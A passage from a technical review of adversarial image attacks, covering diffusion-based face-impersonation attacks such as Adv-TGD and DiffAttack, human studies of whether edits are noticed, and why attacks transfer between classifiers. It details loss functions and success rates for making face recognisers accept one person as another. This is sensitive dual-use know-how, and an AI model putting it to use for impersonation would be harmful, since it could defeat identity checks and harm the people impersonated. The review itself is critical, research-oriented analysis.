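| Method | What the attack adjusts | When | What preserves the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Diffusion | Latent | Every denoising step | Source's eyes, nose and mouth as input |
| DiffAIM | Latent | Last 20 of 100 steps, ten updates each | Recorded noise and a penalty on changes in structure |
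| Adv-CPG | Latent, with the target's features as an extra input | Every one of 50 steps | Image features of the source's face |
| Adv-TGD | Small additions to the network's weights | One noise level, 65 updates | Mask, denoising loss and blending |
| DiffAttack | Small additions to the network's weights | One noise level, 45 updates | Partly noised copy of the source |

None of these attacks optimises a text embedding. Where there is a prompt, it guides the model, and the attack adjusts something else.

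### Adv-TGD

Ahmadieh and Karimian published Adv-TGD in June 2026. It uses LoRA, an efficient way to retrain a large network. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B · A. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it holds about a million numbers, while B and A together hold about 33,000 at rank 16, the rank Adv-TGD uses. Adv-TGD trains a new set of these thin matrices for each pair of source and target.

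The vision-language model LLaVA first writes a description of the target's face, such as a man with a square face, blue eyes and glasses, which the diffusion model uses as its prompt. A mask then limits changes to the eyes, nose, mouth and jawline, plus any other spots where the substitute recognisers respond most strongly to changes towards the target.

In each update, the attack noises the source's latent to a fixed level, 60% of the way up the noise scale, estimates the clean latent in one step, and keeps the result only inside the mask. Three terms in the loss concern identity, each averaged over the substitutes:

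L_id = max( τ + Δ − cos(e_adv, e_tgt), 0 )
L_dir = 1 − cos( e_adv − e_src, e_tgt − e_src )
L_src = max( cos(e_adv, e_src) − m, 0 )

The vectors e_adv, e_src and e_tgt are the embeddings of the edited, source and target faces, τ is the recogniser's acceptance threshold, and Δ and m are small margins. L_id falls to zero once the edited face clears the threshold for matching the target by a small margin. L_dir rewards movement in the direction from source to target. L_src, which had no equivalent in Flux-Guard, penalises any remaining similarity to the source.

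A fourth term works against these three because it penalises errors in predicting the noise inside the mask, and a correct prediction would restore the source's own face. Late in the process, a fifth term compares the edited face with the description of the target. Finally, the attack blends the face back into the original photograph.

On a sample of CelebA-HQ photographs with IR152 as the recogniser, the full method succeeded 91.0% of the time. The rate fell to 84.6% without L_src, 86.2% without L_dir, and 87.8% without the text term. The text term therefore helps, but most of the success comes from the identity terms.

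### DiffAttack

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) followed in July with a simpler version. It is unrelated to an earlier attack of the same name on ImageNet classifiers. It also trains LoRA additions for each pair and uses the same three kinds of identity term, but it drops the mask, the text term and the denoising loss, so nothing in its objective rewards keeping the source's appearance. The paper's formal problem statement limits how far the picture may move from the original, but the loss includes no such limit. Only the partly noised copy that every update starts from and the small number of updates keep the picture close to the source.

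They argue that masks leave visible halos around the face, and that a model free to change the whole picture will match the new face to its background. In the Adv-TGD paper, they had tested almost this design as an alternative, with a success rate of 88.5%, and rejected it for "severe background distortion".

### Success against unseen recognisers

Both papers use 1,000 source photographs from CelebA-HQ and 1,000 from FFHQ, another collection of high-quality portraits. Each set has five targets, with 200 photographs per target. Both papers also use the four recognisers that Yin and colleagues used in 2021. Each recogniser takes a turn as the black box while the other three act as substitutes. The false accept rate is 1 in 100.

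The table gives the percentage of CelebA-HQ pictures that each unseen recogniser accepted as the target. The first row gives the minimum cosine similarity for a match.

| | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.167 | 0.241 | 0.409 | 0.302 |
| Untouched photographs | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Adv-Diffusion, own paper | 53.3 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 73.0 |
| Adv-CPG, own paper | 77.0 | 88.7 | 63.5 | 88.0 |
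| DiffAIM, own paper | 84.9 | 98.3 | 79.7 | 96.9 |
| DiffAIM, in both 2026 papers | 80.6 | 90.4 | 64.1 | 93.1 |
| Adv-TGD | 90.6 | 94.8 | 63.4 | 96.2 |
| DiffAttack | 89.5 | 93.7 | 62.6 | 95.0 |

Over both collections, Adv-TGD averaged 85.9% and DiffAttack 84.9%, compared with 82.9% for DiffAIM in the same tables. Ahmadieh and Karimian call each of their two methods the state of the art, but their DiffAttack comparison leaves out the higher score they had reported for Adv-TGD a month earlier.

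The lead over DiffAIM is also doubtful. DiffAIM did better than both new methods on FaceNet, even in the tables where it ranks below them. In its own paper, it averaged 90.0% on CelebA-HQ, compared with 86.3% for Adv-TGD. DiffAIM's test used four targets instead of five, and some faces are easier to impersonate than others, so the two averages don't show which method is stronger.

The two 2026 papers report the same 56 success rates for seven older methods used as baselines, and 53 of these equal the corresponding number in the Adv-CPG paper multiplied by 0.97. This suggests that Ahmadieh and Karimian scaled that paper's results instead of running the older attacks on their own pairs. Neither paper mentions this match. The lower figures make the older methods look slightly weaker (DiffAM's average falls from 76.8% to 74.5%).

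DiffAttack's results show a similar pattern. Each of its eight success rates is about 0.988 times Adv-TGD's. Two attacks measured separately on four recognisers and two collections would be unlikely to differ by the same ratio every time. The paper doesn't explain this either, so DiffAttack's results shouldn't count as independent confirmation that the approach works.

### Image-quality scores

The papers use three automatic measures of image quality. PSNR is based on the average squared difference from the original pixels, and a higher score means a smaller difference. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas, and equals 1 for identical pictures. FID compares the overall statistics of the edited pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

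| Method | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-TGD | 25.90 | 28.18 | 0.981 |
| DiffAttack | 27.58 | 24.54 | 0.961 |
| DiffAIM, own paper | 15.56 | 27.68 | 0.811 |
| DiffAIM, in the 2026 papers | 23.23 | 24.39 or 25.39 | 0.739 |
| Adv-CPG, in the 2026 papers | 26.07 | 28.23 or 29.99 | 0.897 |
| Adv-Diffusion, in the 2026 papers | 22.58 | 27.85 or 28.85 | 0.805 |

Where two PSNR values appear, the first is from the Adv-TGD paper and the second from the DiffAttack paper. The higher values for Adv-CPG and Adv-Diffusion match those in the Adv-CPG paper. Adv-TGD nearly matches the best of the diffusion methods if the lower values are used, but is clearly behind two of them if the higher values are used.

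A PSNR of 28.18 corresponds to a typical change of about 10 per pixel value on the 255-point scale, and 24.54 to about 15. These are averages over the whole picture, so they understate how much a method changes the face if it edits only the face. If the face fills 30% of a photograph and the rest stays the same, a typical change of 10 overall means about 18 within the face, and an overall SSIM of 0.981 means about 0.94 there.

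### What the Face++ scores measure

Ahmadieh and Karimian also tested DiffAttack on Face++, the commercial service that Qiu and colleagues had attacked. They submitted edited faces with the target's photograph and printed the service's confidence score, from 0 to 100, next to each example. They highlight scores of 76.6 and 76.1 for DiffAttack. In the same set of examples, Adv-Diffusion reached 78.4, and TIP-IM, the noise-based method, reached 75.7.

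Face++ tells customers that its score is a model-specific measure of similarity and advises them not to read it as the probability that two faces belong to the same person. According to its product page, *Face Comparing (1:1)*, the service returns thresholds with each score for deciding whether the faces match. Ahmadieh and Karimian don't report these thresholds, how many pictures they submitted, an average score, or how many pictures would have counted as a match. They show that a few selected pictures scored in the seventies, but they don't give a success rate.

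The evidence for the other methods is a little better. For Adv-TGD, Ahmadieh and Karimian submitted 100 pairs from each collection and plotted the scores. Wang and colleagues report an average score of about 77.5 for Adv-CPG on Face++, also using 100 pictures from each of two collections, and DiffAIM averaged about 72 in a test of the same size. These averages are hard to compare across papers because Face++ warns that scores can shift with the version of the model. In 2019, Qiu and colleagues counted matches at stated false accept rates, which is a much more informative measure.

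### Compared with the translation networks

AMT-GAN, the makeup network, is the best basis for comparing the two generations because researchers have tested it alongside diffusion attacks. It averaged 29.6% in the Adv-CPG paper, compared with 79.7% for Adv-CPG, and 44.9% on CelebA-HQ in the DiffAIM paper, compared with 90.0% for DiffAIM. In both tests, the diffusion attack's average was at least twice as high.

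However, AMT-GAN fooled IR152 12.1% of the time in one paper and 35.1% in the other, even though both used the same collection of faces and the same threshold. The choice of targets probably accounts for much of this difference. AMT-GAN is also only allowed to change the makeup, while the diffusion attacks can reshape the jaw or the eyes, which explains part of their advantage.

The results are even harder to compare with those of the NEC study and SemanticAdv. Kakizaki and Yoshida's models identified each face as one of a fixed list of people, and their transfer attack used one substitute model instead of three. Qiu and colleagues tested SemanticAdv at false accept rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The diffusion papers report results only at 1 in 100, so it's unclear how many of their pictures would pass at those stricter thresholds.

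The new attacks are much slower per picture. Adv-TGD took 88 seconds for each one on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, so 1,000 pictures would take about a day. A trained generator like AdvGAN or the NEC generator is almost instant by comparison, but it needs long training for each new target. Adv-TGD can start on any pair of photographs immediately, so it suits someone who wants one good picture of one target.

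Adv-TGD isn't obviously more efficient than its predecessor. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise earlier diffusion attacks for relying on iterative optimisation, but Adv-TGD is also iterative, with 65 updates per picture. Liu and colleagues needed 62 seconds for two pictures on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The DiffAttack paper gives no running time, but the similar full-image variant of Adv-TGD took 42 seconds.

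### A disguise or a partial face swap?

A face swap puts one person's features into a photograph of another and keeps the hair, pose, lighting and background. Every recogniser would match a perfect swap to the target at any threshold, because the face would be the target's. The swap could also score well on SSIM and FID. The main measurements in these papers therefore can't distinguish a successful disguise from a swap, and a method could improve its success rate by copying more of the target's face.

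If an edited face looks like the target to people as well as to the recogniser, it isn't an adversarial example. It may still pass an identity check, but as a forged portrait of the target. It doesn't work for a user who wants to post photographs in which people can still recognise her.

Passing the threshold doesn't require a swap. IR152's threshold is a similarity of 0.167, and unrelated faces usually score near zero. If the source and target score near zero with each other, an edited face could have a similarity of 0.17 to the target and still have a similarity of 0.98 to the source.

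But the objectives of Adv-TGD and DiffAttack push the face much further than this. L_src penalises the similarity to the source that such a small edit would preserve. L_dir also keeps pulling after the face has passed the threshold. Adv-TGD scales all embeddings to length one, so they lie on a sphere, and a straight line from the source through the target meets the sphere only at those two points. L_dir therefore reaches zero only when the edited face has exactly the target's embedding. The faces may not reach that point, because the pull is weak near the end and the attack stops after a fixed number of updates. The papers don't report how similar the finished faces still are to their sources.

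Ahmadieh and Karimian's own descriptions suggest a partial face swap. In the Adv-TGD paper, they write that the source face gradually takes on the target's structural features, and later updates refine the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target. They also chose a blending method that discards the source's fine facial detail, because restoring it would undo the attack. In the DiffAttack paper, they call the methods they compare "adversarial face swaps".

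Adv-CPG has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues show portraits made with increasing attack strength and observe that the features increasingly resemble the target's. DiffAIM's objective includes a term that pushes the picture's high-level features away from the source's, although the edited face must still look like the same person to human viewers.

Fine noise, as well as a visible change of identity, could help explain the success rates. When Ahmadieh and Karimian moved Adv-TGD to FLUX.1, the model behind Flux-Guard, they found that it tended to fool recognisers partly with such noise. With Stable Diffusion, their frequency analysis of one example found mostly broad changes, which they attribute to the shape of the jaw and the depth of the face. They present this as evidence that the attack does more than add noise, but changing the shape of someone's face would also make the person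 look like somebody else.

The Adv-TGD and DiffAttack papers claim that people can't detect the edits, or still see the source, but they support these claims with sample pictures and automatic scores, without a study of human viewers. The DiffAIM and Adv-CPG papers rely on the same kinds of evidence. Liu and colleagues showed 27 people a source photograph with three attacked versions of the face and asked them to choose the best picture, based on its quality and whether it seemed to contain an attack. Adv-Diffusion received 65.6% of the votes, a noise attack 22.6% and AMT-GAN 11.8%. Liu and colleagues didn't ask whether the pictures still showed the same person, and human ratings of diffusion attacks on ImageNet can't answer that question either.

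A direct test would be to show viewers an edited face beside different photographs of the source and the target, and ask which of the two people it shows. Responses to unedited photographs and deliberate face swaps would provide a basis for comparison. Pairs of different sexes would be especially useful, because a drift towards the target should be easy to see. Ahmadieh and Karimian cite the weakness of earlier attacks on such pairs as a reason for building DiffAttack, but don't report separate results for them.

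## Whether people notice the changes

Testing whether an attack's pictures look untouched requires human viewers. Fazlija and colleagues outlined a standard procedure for online studies in *How Real Is Real?* (2024) and later developed it into SCOOTER. They used SCOOTER to test six attacks with 346 people, and all six failed to produce pictures that looked untouched.

### How SCOOTER works

Participants come from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and must pass two checks before they start. The first is a colour-vision test with five dotted plates. A single mistake excludes a participant, because someone who sees colours poorly would miss many of the changes and make an attack look better than it is. For the second, participants read an explanation of common edits and then must pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers modified these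 pictures by hand in a photo editor so that participants wouldn't learn to spot one particular attack.

Each participant then rates 106 pictures, one at a time. Fifty are untouched ImageNet photographs, 50 are attacked ones and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted photographs, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers discard the ratings of anyone who fails two or more checks.

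The ratings run from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The software draws the pictures at random from a large pool, so participants rarely see both an attacked picture and its original.

### The equivalence test

If R(x) is a person's rating of picture x, an attack counts as imperceptible when

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

Here x′ is an attacked picture, x is an untouched one from the same collection, E is the average rating and Δ is the tolerance, which Fazlija and colleagues set at 0.2. If the untouched pictures average 0.9, the attacked pictures must average between 0.7 and 1.1. The attacked pictures' average doesn't have to reach 2, because many ImageNet photographs are old or badly lit, and people have doubts about those too.

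The researchers chose the tolerance by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. The groups' average rating of untouched photographs varied most in the first experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings vary by chance, not how large a difference must be to matter to a viewer.

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the averages may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test instead assumes that the averages differ by more than the tolerance and checks whether the data contradict that. SCOOTER tests for equivalence with two one-sided tests, one for each end of the permitted range, and an attack must pass both.

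Suppose a small study finds that untouched pictures score 0.5 higher than attacked ones, with a standard error of 0.4. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but that doesn't show that people can't tell the pictures apart. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16, well past the tolerance, so the attack fails the equivalence test. If a larger study finds a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the attack passes.

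### Ratings of the six attacks

The hue-saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour pictures. The other three attacks use diffusion models. DiffAttack (the ImageNet attack, not the later face attack of the same name) adjusts a picture's latent and is designed to preserve the picture's structure. AdvPP generates pictures that stay close to the original's meaning but are likely to be misclassified. ACA searches a diffusion model's latent space for pictures with similar content that the classifier gets wrong.

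Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on noise. They ran each attack on 2,966 photographs that the model classified correctly, and showed people only the altered versions that it misclassified. A separate group of people rated the pictures from each attack.

| Attack | Raters | Untouched | Attacked | Gap | Success against ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
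| Hue-saturation shift | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1 |
| ACA | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8 |

These results are much stronger evidence that people see a difference than a failed equivalence test alone, which a small study could produce even if people saw none. For every attack, the test against the upper limit gave a p-value of 1.000, so a test for a gap larger than 0.2 would have been highly significant. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the tolerance.

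SCOOTER's raters thought images from the simplest attack, a hue-saturation shift, looked less modified than those from two more elaborate recolouring methods, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. Bhattad and colleagues, who developed cAdv, had dismissed the shift as easy for people to spot. The shift tended to leave a greyish tint, while cAdv added distinctive patches of colour and Natural Color Fool often coloured the whole picture strongly. However, the shift fooled the model on only about 420 photographs, which may have been unusually easy ones.

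AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the untouched photographs, so the gap between the ratings of untouched and attacked pictures is a better measure than the rating of the attacked pictures alone. Participants in these two experiments took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. ACA's pictures only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. SCOOTER doesn't ask people to name the object, so it can't show whether they would still give these pictures the original label.

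In Fazlija and colleagues' results, attacks with higher success rates tended to have larger gaps, although they conclude that success rate doesn't correlate with how unmodified the pictures look. With 50 more raters, they tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which looks for the smallest change that works and doesn't have access to the target model. It also failed the equivalence test, but it had the smallest gap (1.01) and the lowest success rate (3.6%). Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82, or 0.71 without the seventh. This suggests a trade-off between fooling the model and escaping notice, but seven attacks are too few to confirm it.

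### GPT-4o and automatic scores as substitutes

A SCOOTER study costs about $293 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried replacing the human raters with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images. They gave it similar instructions and showed it one picture at a time, for less than $5 per attack. It rated 96% of the untouched photographs as real. For four of the six attacks (the three recolouring attacks and DiffAttack), it rated 89 to 95% of the pictures as modified.

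GPT-4o did worse on the other two attacks, flagging 61% of ACA's pictures and only 29% of AdvPP's. It gave AdvPP an average rating of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people gave it −0.52. Researchers can therefore skip a human study when GPT-4o flags most of an attack's pictures, but a high rating from it doesn't show that people would be fooled.

Automatic quality measures were less useful. Natural Color Fool, which people rated worst, came first when the researchers combined eight of these measures. This comparison is partly unfair because several of the measures compare whole collections of pictures and can depend on their size. One of them, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger for small collections, and the two attacks with the fewest successful pictures had the largest distances.

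The scores for individual pictures avoid this problem but still matched people's ratings poorly. Fazlija and colleagues compared the ratings with 15 of these scores, including PSNR and SSIM, which the face-attack papers use as evidence of quality. The best, TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for the hue-saturation shift, but only 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv.

### Why earlier studies reached kinder verdicts

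Earlier studies that did ask people mostly asked something easier for an attack to pass.

| Study | Viewers | What they saw | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattad and colleagues | 598 | Original and cAdv picture for three seconds | Which is more realistic? | 47.6% chose cAdv |
| Qiu and colleagues | 77 | Original and edited face for two seconds | Which is more reasonable? | 39.1 to 45.4% chose SemanticAdv |
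| Kakizaki and Yoshida | Five per pair | Original and edited face | Is it the same person? | 76.6% said yes |
| Fazlija and colleagues | 346 | One picture at a time | How modified does it look? | All six attacks failed |

The cAdv study had plenty of viewers, so its result, which was more favourable to the attack, comes from its design. Viewers had three seconds to see both pictures, while SCOOTER's raters spent about six seconds on each one. Making viewers choose between two pictures could also have favoured the one with more attractive colours. Bhattad and colleagues made the cAdv pictures to fool ordinary networks, whereas SCOOTER's target network was trained to resist small changes, so fooling it may have required more obvious ones.

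SCOOTER is also a stricter test than everyday viewing. It recruits people with an advertisement about how good they are at detecting modified images, and instructs them to treat unnatural colours as a sign of editing. Half the pictures they rate are attacked. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less.

Some studies compare attacked pictures with a baseline that already looks odd. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), workers judged 70.8% of one kind of attacked picture and 74.3% of another to be real rather than generated, close to the 74.7% for unattacked pictures. But the unattacked pictures also came from a generator, StyleGAN, so the test shows only that the attack made generated pictures slightly less convincing.

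Small samples add to the uncertainty. *IAP* (2025) tested an attack that hides noise in a small patch of the picture, and reported that people detected it 4.2% of the time. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, each judged ten image pairs from this attack, which gives about 12 correct detections in 280 judgements. They also saw ten pairs from an older attack with easily visible patches, and spotted 94.5% of those. The fainter patches may have looked clean by comparison.

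Questions about identity, like the one in the NEC study, don't measure whether people notice the changes. People can recognise a friend in a photograph and still see that someone has changed her hair colour on a computer. A picture that passes SCOOTER could also, in principle, show a different person.

### When it matters that people notice

A picture that looks edited can still do harm if only software examines it, as with an upload filter or a face search engine. The attack is no longer stealthy when a person checks the picture, especially someone told to look for editing, such as a clerk reviewing photographs for identity documents.

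Even people who notice an edit may not suspect an attack. SCOOTER's instructions count an Instagram filter as a modification, but filtered portraits are ordinary on social media. A user who wants to hide from face search may not mind if friends can tell she retouched her picture. Whether an image has been modified, as SCOOTER asks, is less relevant to makeup that someone actually wears, because a photograph of it is unedited.

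The averages also don't show how much the pictures differ. An attacker may need only one convincing picture and can discard the rest. AdvPP's average of −0.52 is low enough for the method to fail, but close enough to the middle of the scale that some of its pictures probably passed as real. SCOOTER therefore refutes the claim that these attacks generally produce pictures that look untouched, but doesn't show that they never do.

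The choice of target model also limits the result. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colours in their recoloured pictures were stronger than in the samples printed in the original papers. They suggest that the original papers may have shown flattering examples, or that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 forced the attacks to change more. Testing the same attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 could separate these explanations. The participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, but no age group came close to rating the attacked pictures as real.

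### No equivalent test for faces

All the pictures came from ImageNet's general categories, and none of the attacks was a face attack, so the results don't easily carry over to faces. People are good at seeing when a face looks wrong, but they are also used to portraits with makeup, filters and studio light. No face study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined ratings of editing with a test of equivalence to untouched photographs.

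*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to testing whether people notice the changes. It compared 12 methods of hiding a person's identity, including Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN and DiffAM. People rated single faces on a scale from definitely edited to definitely a real photo. LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two pictures look, had no detectable relation to how natural people found each method's faces. Viewers also judged whether faces showed the same person, and they could still plainly recognise faces altered by noise-based methods that fooled face recognisers.

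Shapira and colleagues tested how strong an edit could be before a face looked like someone else's. They asked 181 people whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Accuracy was about 85% on unedited pairs and 65 to 70% with mild edits from the two attacks tested, BoundStyle and DiffPrivate. At the strongest settings it fell to 47% for one attack and 33% for the other. Guessing would give 50%, so many viewers probably took the edited face for somebody else. Attacks at those settings no longer meet the requirement that a person give the picture the same label.

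Other recent studies asked about quality or preference:

- In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people rate visible flaws in original and relit faces from 1 to 5.
- *AuraMask* (2026), which develops protective photo filters, ran two studies of 315 people each. Participants saw the original beside the filtered version and rated how acceptable the filter was.
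- *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) asked which protected photographs people would use, and took a choice as proof that the person was still recognisable.

The last of these papers argues that friends won't notice weak changes to a posted photograph because they don't compare it with the original. That is a fair objection to side-by-side tests, but SCOOTER's raters still noticed changes, usually without an original to compare with.

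For faces, too, an edit that is hard to see may achieve little. Wei and colleagues describe an Adv-Makeup picture as looking identical to the original. In their test, with modern recognisers set to a false accept rate of 1 in 100, Adv-Makeup prevented essentially no matches between edited faces and their originals. However, its designers wanted the wearer to pass as somebody else, which this test did not measure.

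## Why the attacks carry over to other models, and which defences work

Recolouring attacks differ greatly in how often they transfer to models whose weights the attacker can't see. In the *Natural Color Fool* tests, Natural Color Fool transferred best and the crude hue-saturation shift came second, while ReColorAdv raised VGG-19's error rate by less than nine percentage points. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports a similar result for newer networks. ReColorAdv fooled the attacker's own models 89.7% of the time, but a network outside that group only 9.1% of the time. Changing colours instead of adding noise is not enough to make an attack transfer.

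### Larger changes and looser searches

The size of the change explains part of the difference. The hue-saturation shift can turn red into green, while ReColorAdv keeps every colour close to where it started. Natural Color Fool also lost most of its transfer when its developers removed the colour library and allowed only small adjustments. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" differs slightly between networks with the same task, so a picture that has only just crossed one network's boundary may still be on the correct side of another's, while a picture far past the first boundary has probably crossed both.

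Liu and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It splits the attacker's models into two groups, one for making the picture and one for checking it:

1. Attack the first group with a fifth of the allowed change.
2. Measure the probability that the second group gives the correct label, and stop if it is below a threshold η.
3. Otherwise, allow another fifth and continue from the current picture.

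They applied this to a style attack, which encodes a picture, rescales the mean and spread of each feature channel, and decodes the result, changing colours and textures together. The attack fooled the unseen network 58.3% of the time, but they chose η by checking results on that same network, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

The search method mattered even more. A simpler version of the style attack fooled the unseen network only 12.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues then added momentum, which averages each step's direction with earlier ones, and randomly resized the picture during the search. This raised the rate to 51.3%, with a tighter limit on the change and before they added the check on size.

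A precise search can overfit by exploiting quirks of the substitute model that other models don't share. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an example from noise attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. A single large step fooled the substitute, ResNet-50, 49.2% of the time and an unseen VGG-16 54.6% of the time. Taking ten smaller steps raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%.

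Random search is less prone to this because it can only find mistakes that are easy to hit. If a share q of all possible recolourings fools the model, the chance of finding one in N random draws is

1 − (1 − q)^N

An attack that tries 1,000 random hues almost always succeeds if 1% of hues fool the model, but only 0.1% of the time if one in a million does. A random hue that succeeds therefore usually belongs to a wide range of hues that fool the model, and another model is more likely to share a wide range than a single precise setting.

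Choosing colours at random can't fully explain why an attack transfers, since ColorFool also does this and transfers worse than the hue-saturation shift. Following the gradient also improved Natural Color Fool's transfer. That attack adjusts only the nine entries of a matrix, which leaves little room to exploit features specific to one network, whereas ReColorAdv adjusts tens of thousands of numbers.

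### Smooth changes

Recolouring usually changes a whole area evenly, so most of the change has a low spatial frequency, whereas noise varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. Smooth changes might transfer better between networks with different designs, because these networks may handle fine detail differently but respond similarly to broad areas of colour.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a partial test because it includes TIM, a version of the standard momentum attack MI-FGSM that blurs the gradient before each step to make the noise smoother. Both attacks had a 57.9% success rate against VGG-16, but TIM succeeded less often than MI-FGSM against Swin, a vision transformer (19.0% against 28.1%). When a diffusion model cleaned the pictures first, TIM succeeded more often (32.3% against 13.3%).

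Smoothness therefore seems to help changes survive cleaning, but it doesn't reliably help them fool an ordinary model. ReColorAdv's changes are smooth too, yet they transfer poorly, which also counts against smoothness as a general explanation.

### Colours as shared clues

Networks trained on the same photographs may share links between colours and labels, such as the link between blue and water that cAdv seemed to exploit. A colour change based on a shared link should work on many networks.

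In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) tested how well networks classify pictures from colour alone. They replaced every pixel in each picture with the picture's average colour. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, an ordinary ResNet18 classified 8.0% of these single-colour images correctly, while versions trained to resist noise classified 15.6 to 17.6% correctly.

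On ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, ordinary networks scored between 0.18% and 0.30%, and none of the noise-trained networks reached 0.5%. Average colour therefore helps classification only very slightly. The test also removes information about where each colour appears, so a network might not respond to the average colour of a street scene but still respond to a blue road.

In a second test, Carletti and colleagues put a plain coloured border around each picture. A border five pixels wide covers less than 9% of an ImageNet picture and hides little of the object. Noise-trained networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as ordinary ones, and their loss varied more with the border's colour. Carletti and colleagues suggest that noise training leaves a network with less effective capacity, so it relies on simple features such as colour.

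This may explain why noise training fails against strong recolouring. Training on noise teaches a network to ignore small changes in each pixel, but the network may then depend more on broad areas of colour, which the hue-saturation shift changes completely. Carletti and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial examples transfer, so their results only indirectly support the idea that different networks rely on the same colour clues. A more direct test would check whether different networks give a recoloured picture the same wrong label.

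### Transfer under one protocol

Papers that introduce attacks often use different models, limits and comparison attacks, which makes their transfer rates hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran more than 100 attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. They made most of the adversarial pictures on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other ordinary networks and five defences. The noise attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

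Their tables include no recolouring attacks. The most similar attack is DiffAttack, the diffusion-based ImageNet attack that Fazlija and colleagues tested on human viewers. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model mislabelled.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Noise-trained network | After DiffPure cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
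| Noise, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 |
| Noise with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 |
| DiffAttack | 92.3 | 51.3 | 30.7 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| OPS, the best noise attack | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 |

DiffAttack beat the standard noise attacks on the two vision transformers (ViT and Swin) and after cleaning, but it was far behind OPS. OPS computes its gradients over many random transformations of the picture and small random changes to it, which is another way to avoid overfitting. DiffAttack had the fifth-highest average of the seven attacks that Wang and colleagues classed as generation-based.

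These rates include the models' ordinary mistakes. The noise-trained network mislabelled about 40% of the pictures even under the weakest attacks, so most of its 45.7% error rate under DiffAttack probably isn't due to the attack. Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing different categories of attack directly. The table doesn't measure how visible the changes are, and DiffAttack gives up some transfer to make its pictures look natural.

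A 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet did take appearance into account. Referees gave a picture no points if its meaning had changed and otherwise scored its quality from 1 to 5. The entrants had no access to the models they had to fool. Liu and colleagues came first out of 1,559 teams with a noise attack that used the size check described above, not with their style attack. Well-designed noise may still be the best choice when an attacker can make any kind of change.

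None of the recolouring papers discussed here tested whether the attacks make a current vision-language model (one that takes in pictures and text and answers in words) misidentify what a picture shows. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an image-captioning model with cAdv in 2019. Fazlija and colleagues showed recoloured pictures to GPT-4o, but asked only whether someone had modified them. Success against ImageNet classifiers is weak evidence that the attacks would work on these newer systems, because their training data and outputs are very different.

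### Attacking the defence itself

A defence can look strong only because the attacker never took it into account. In a transfer test, the attacker uses a model without the defence to make images, then shows them to the defended model. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the images against the complete system, so only this test shows whether the defence would resist an informed attacker.

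Liu and colleagues' results, given in the table as accuracy in percent, show how much this matters. The first two attacks come from other models, while the last is computed on the tested model itself and uses noise of at most 4 out of 255.

| Model | Untouched | Transferred noise | Transferred style attack | Noise computed on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, noise-trained | 67.6 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 39.0 |
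| ResNeXt-101, noise-trained, with denoising | 80.3 | 78.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| Network trained on heavily distorted pictures | 96.1 | 58.9 | 63.2 | 0.0 |
| Large EfficientNet | 99.5 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

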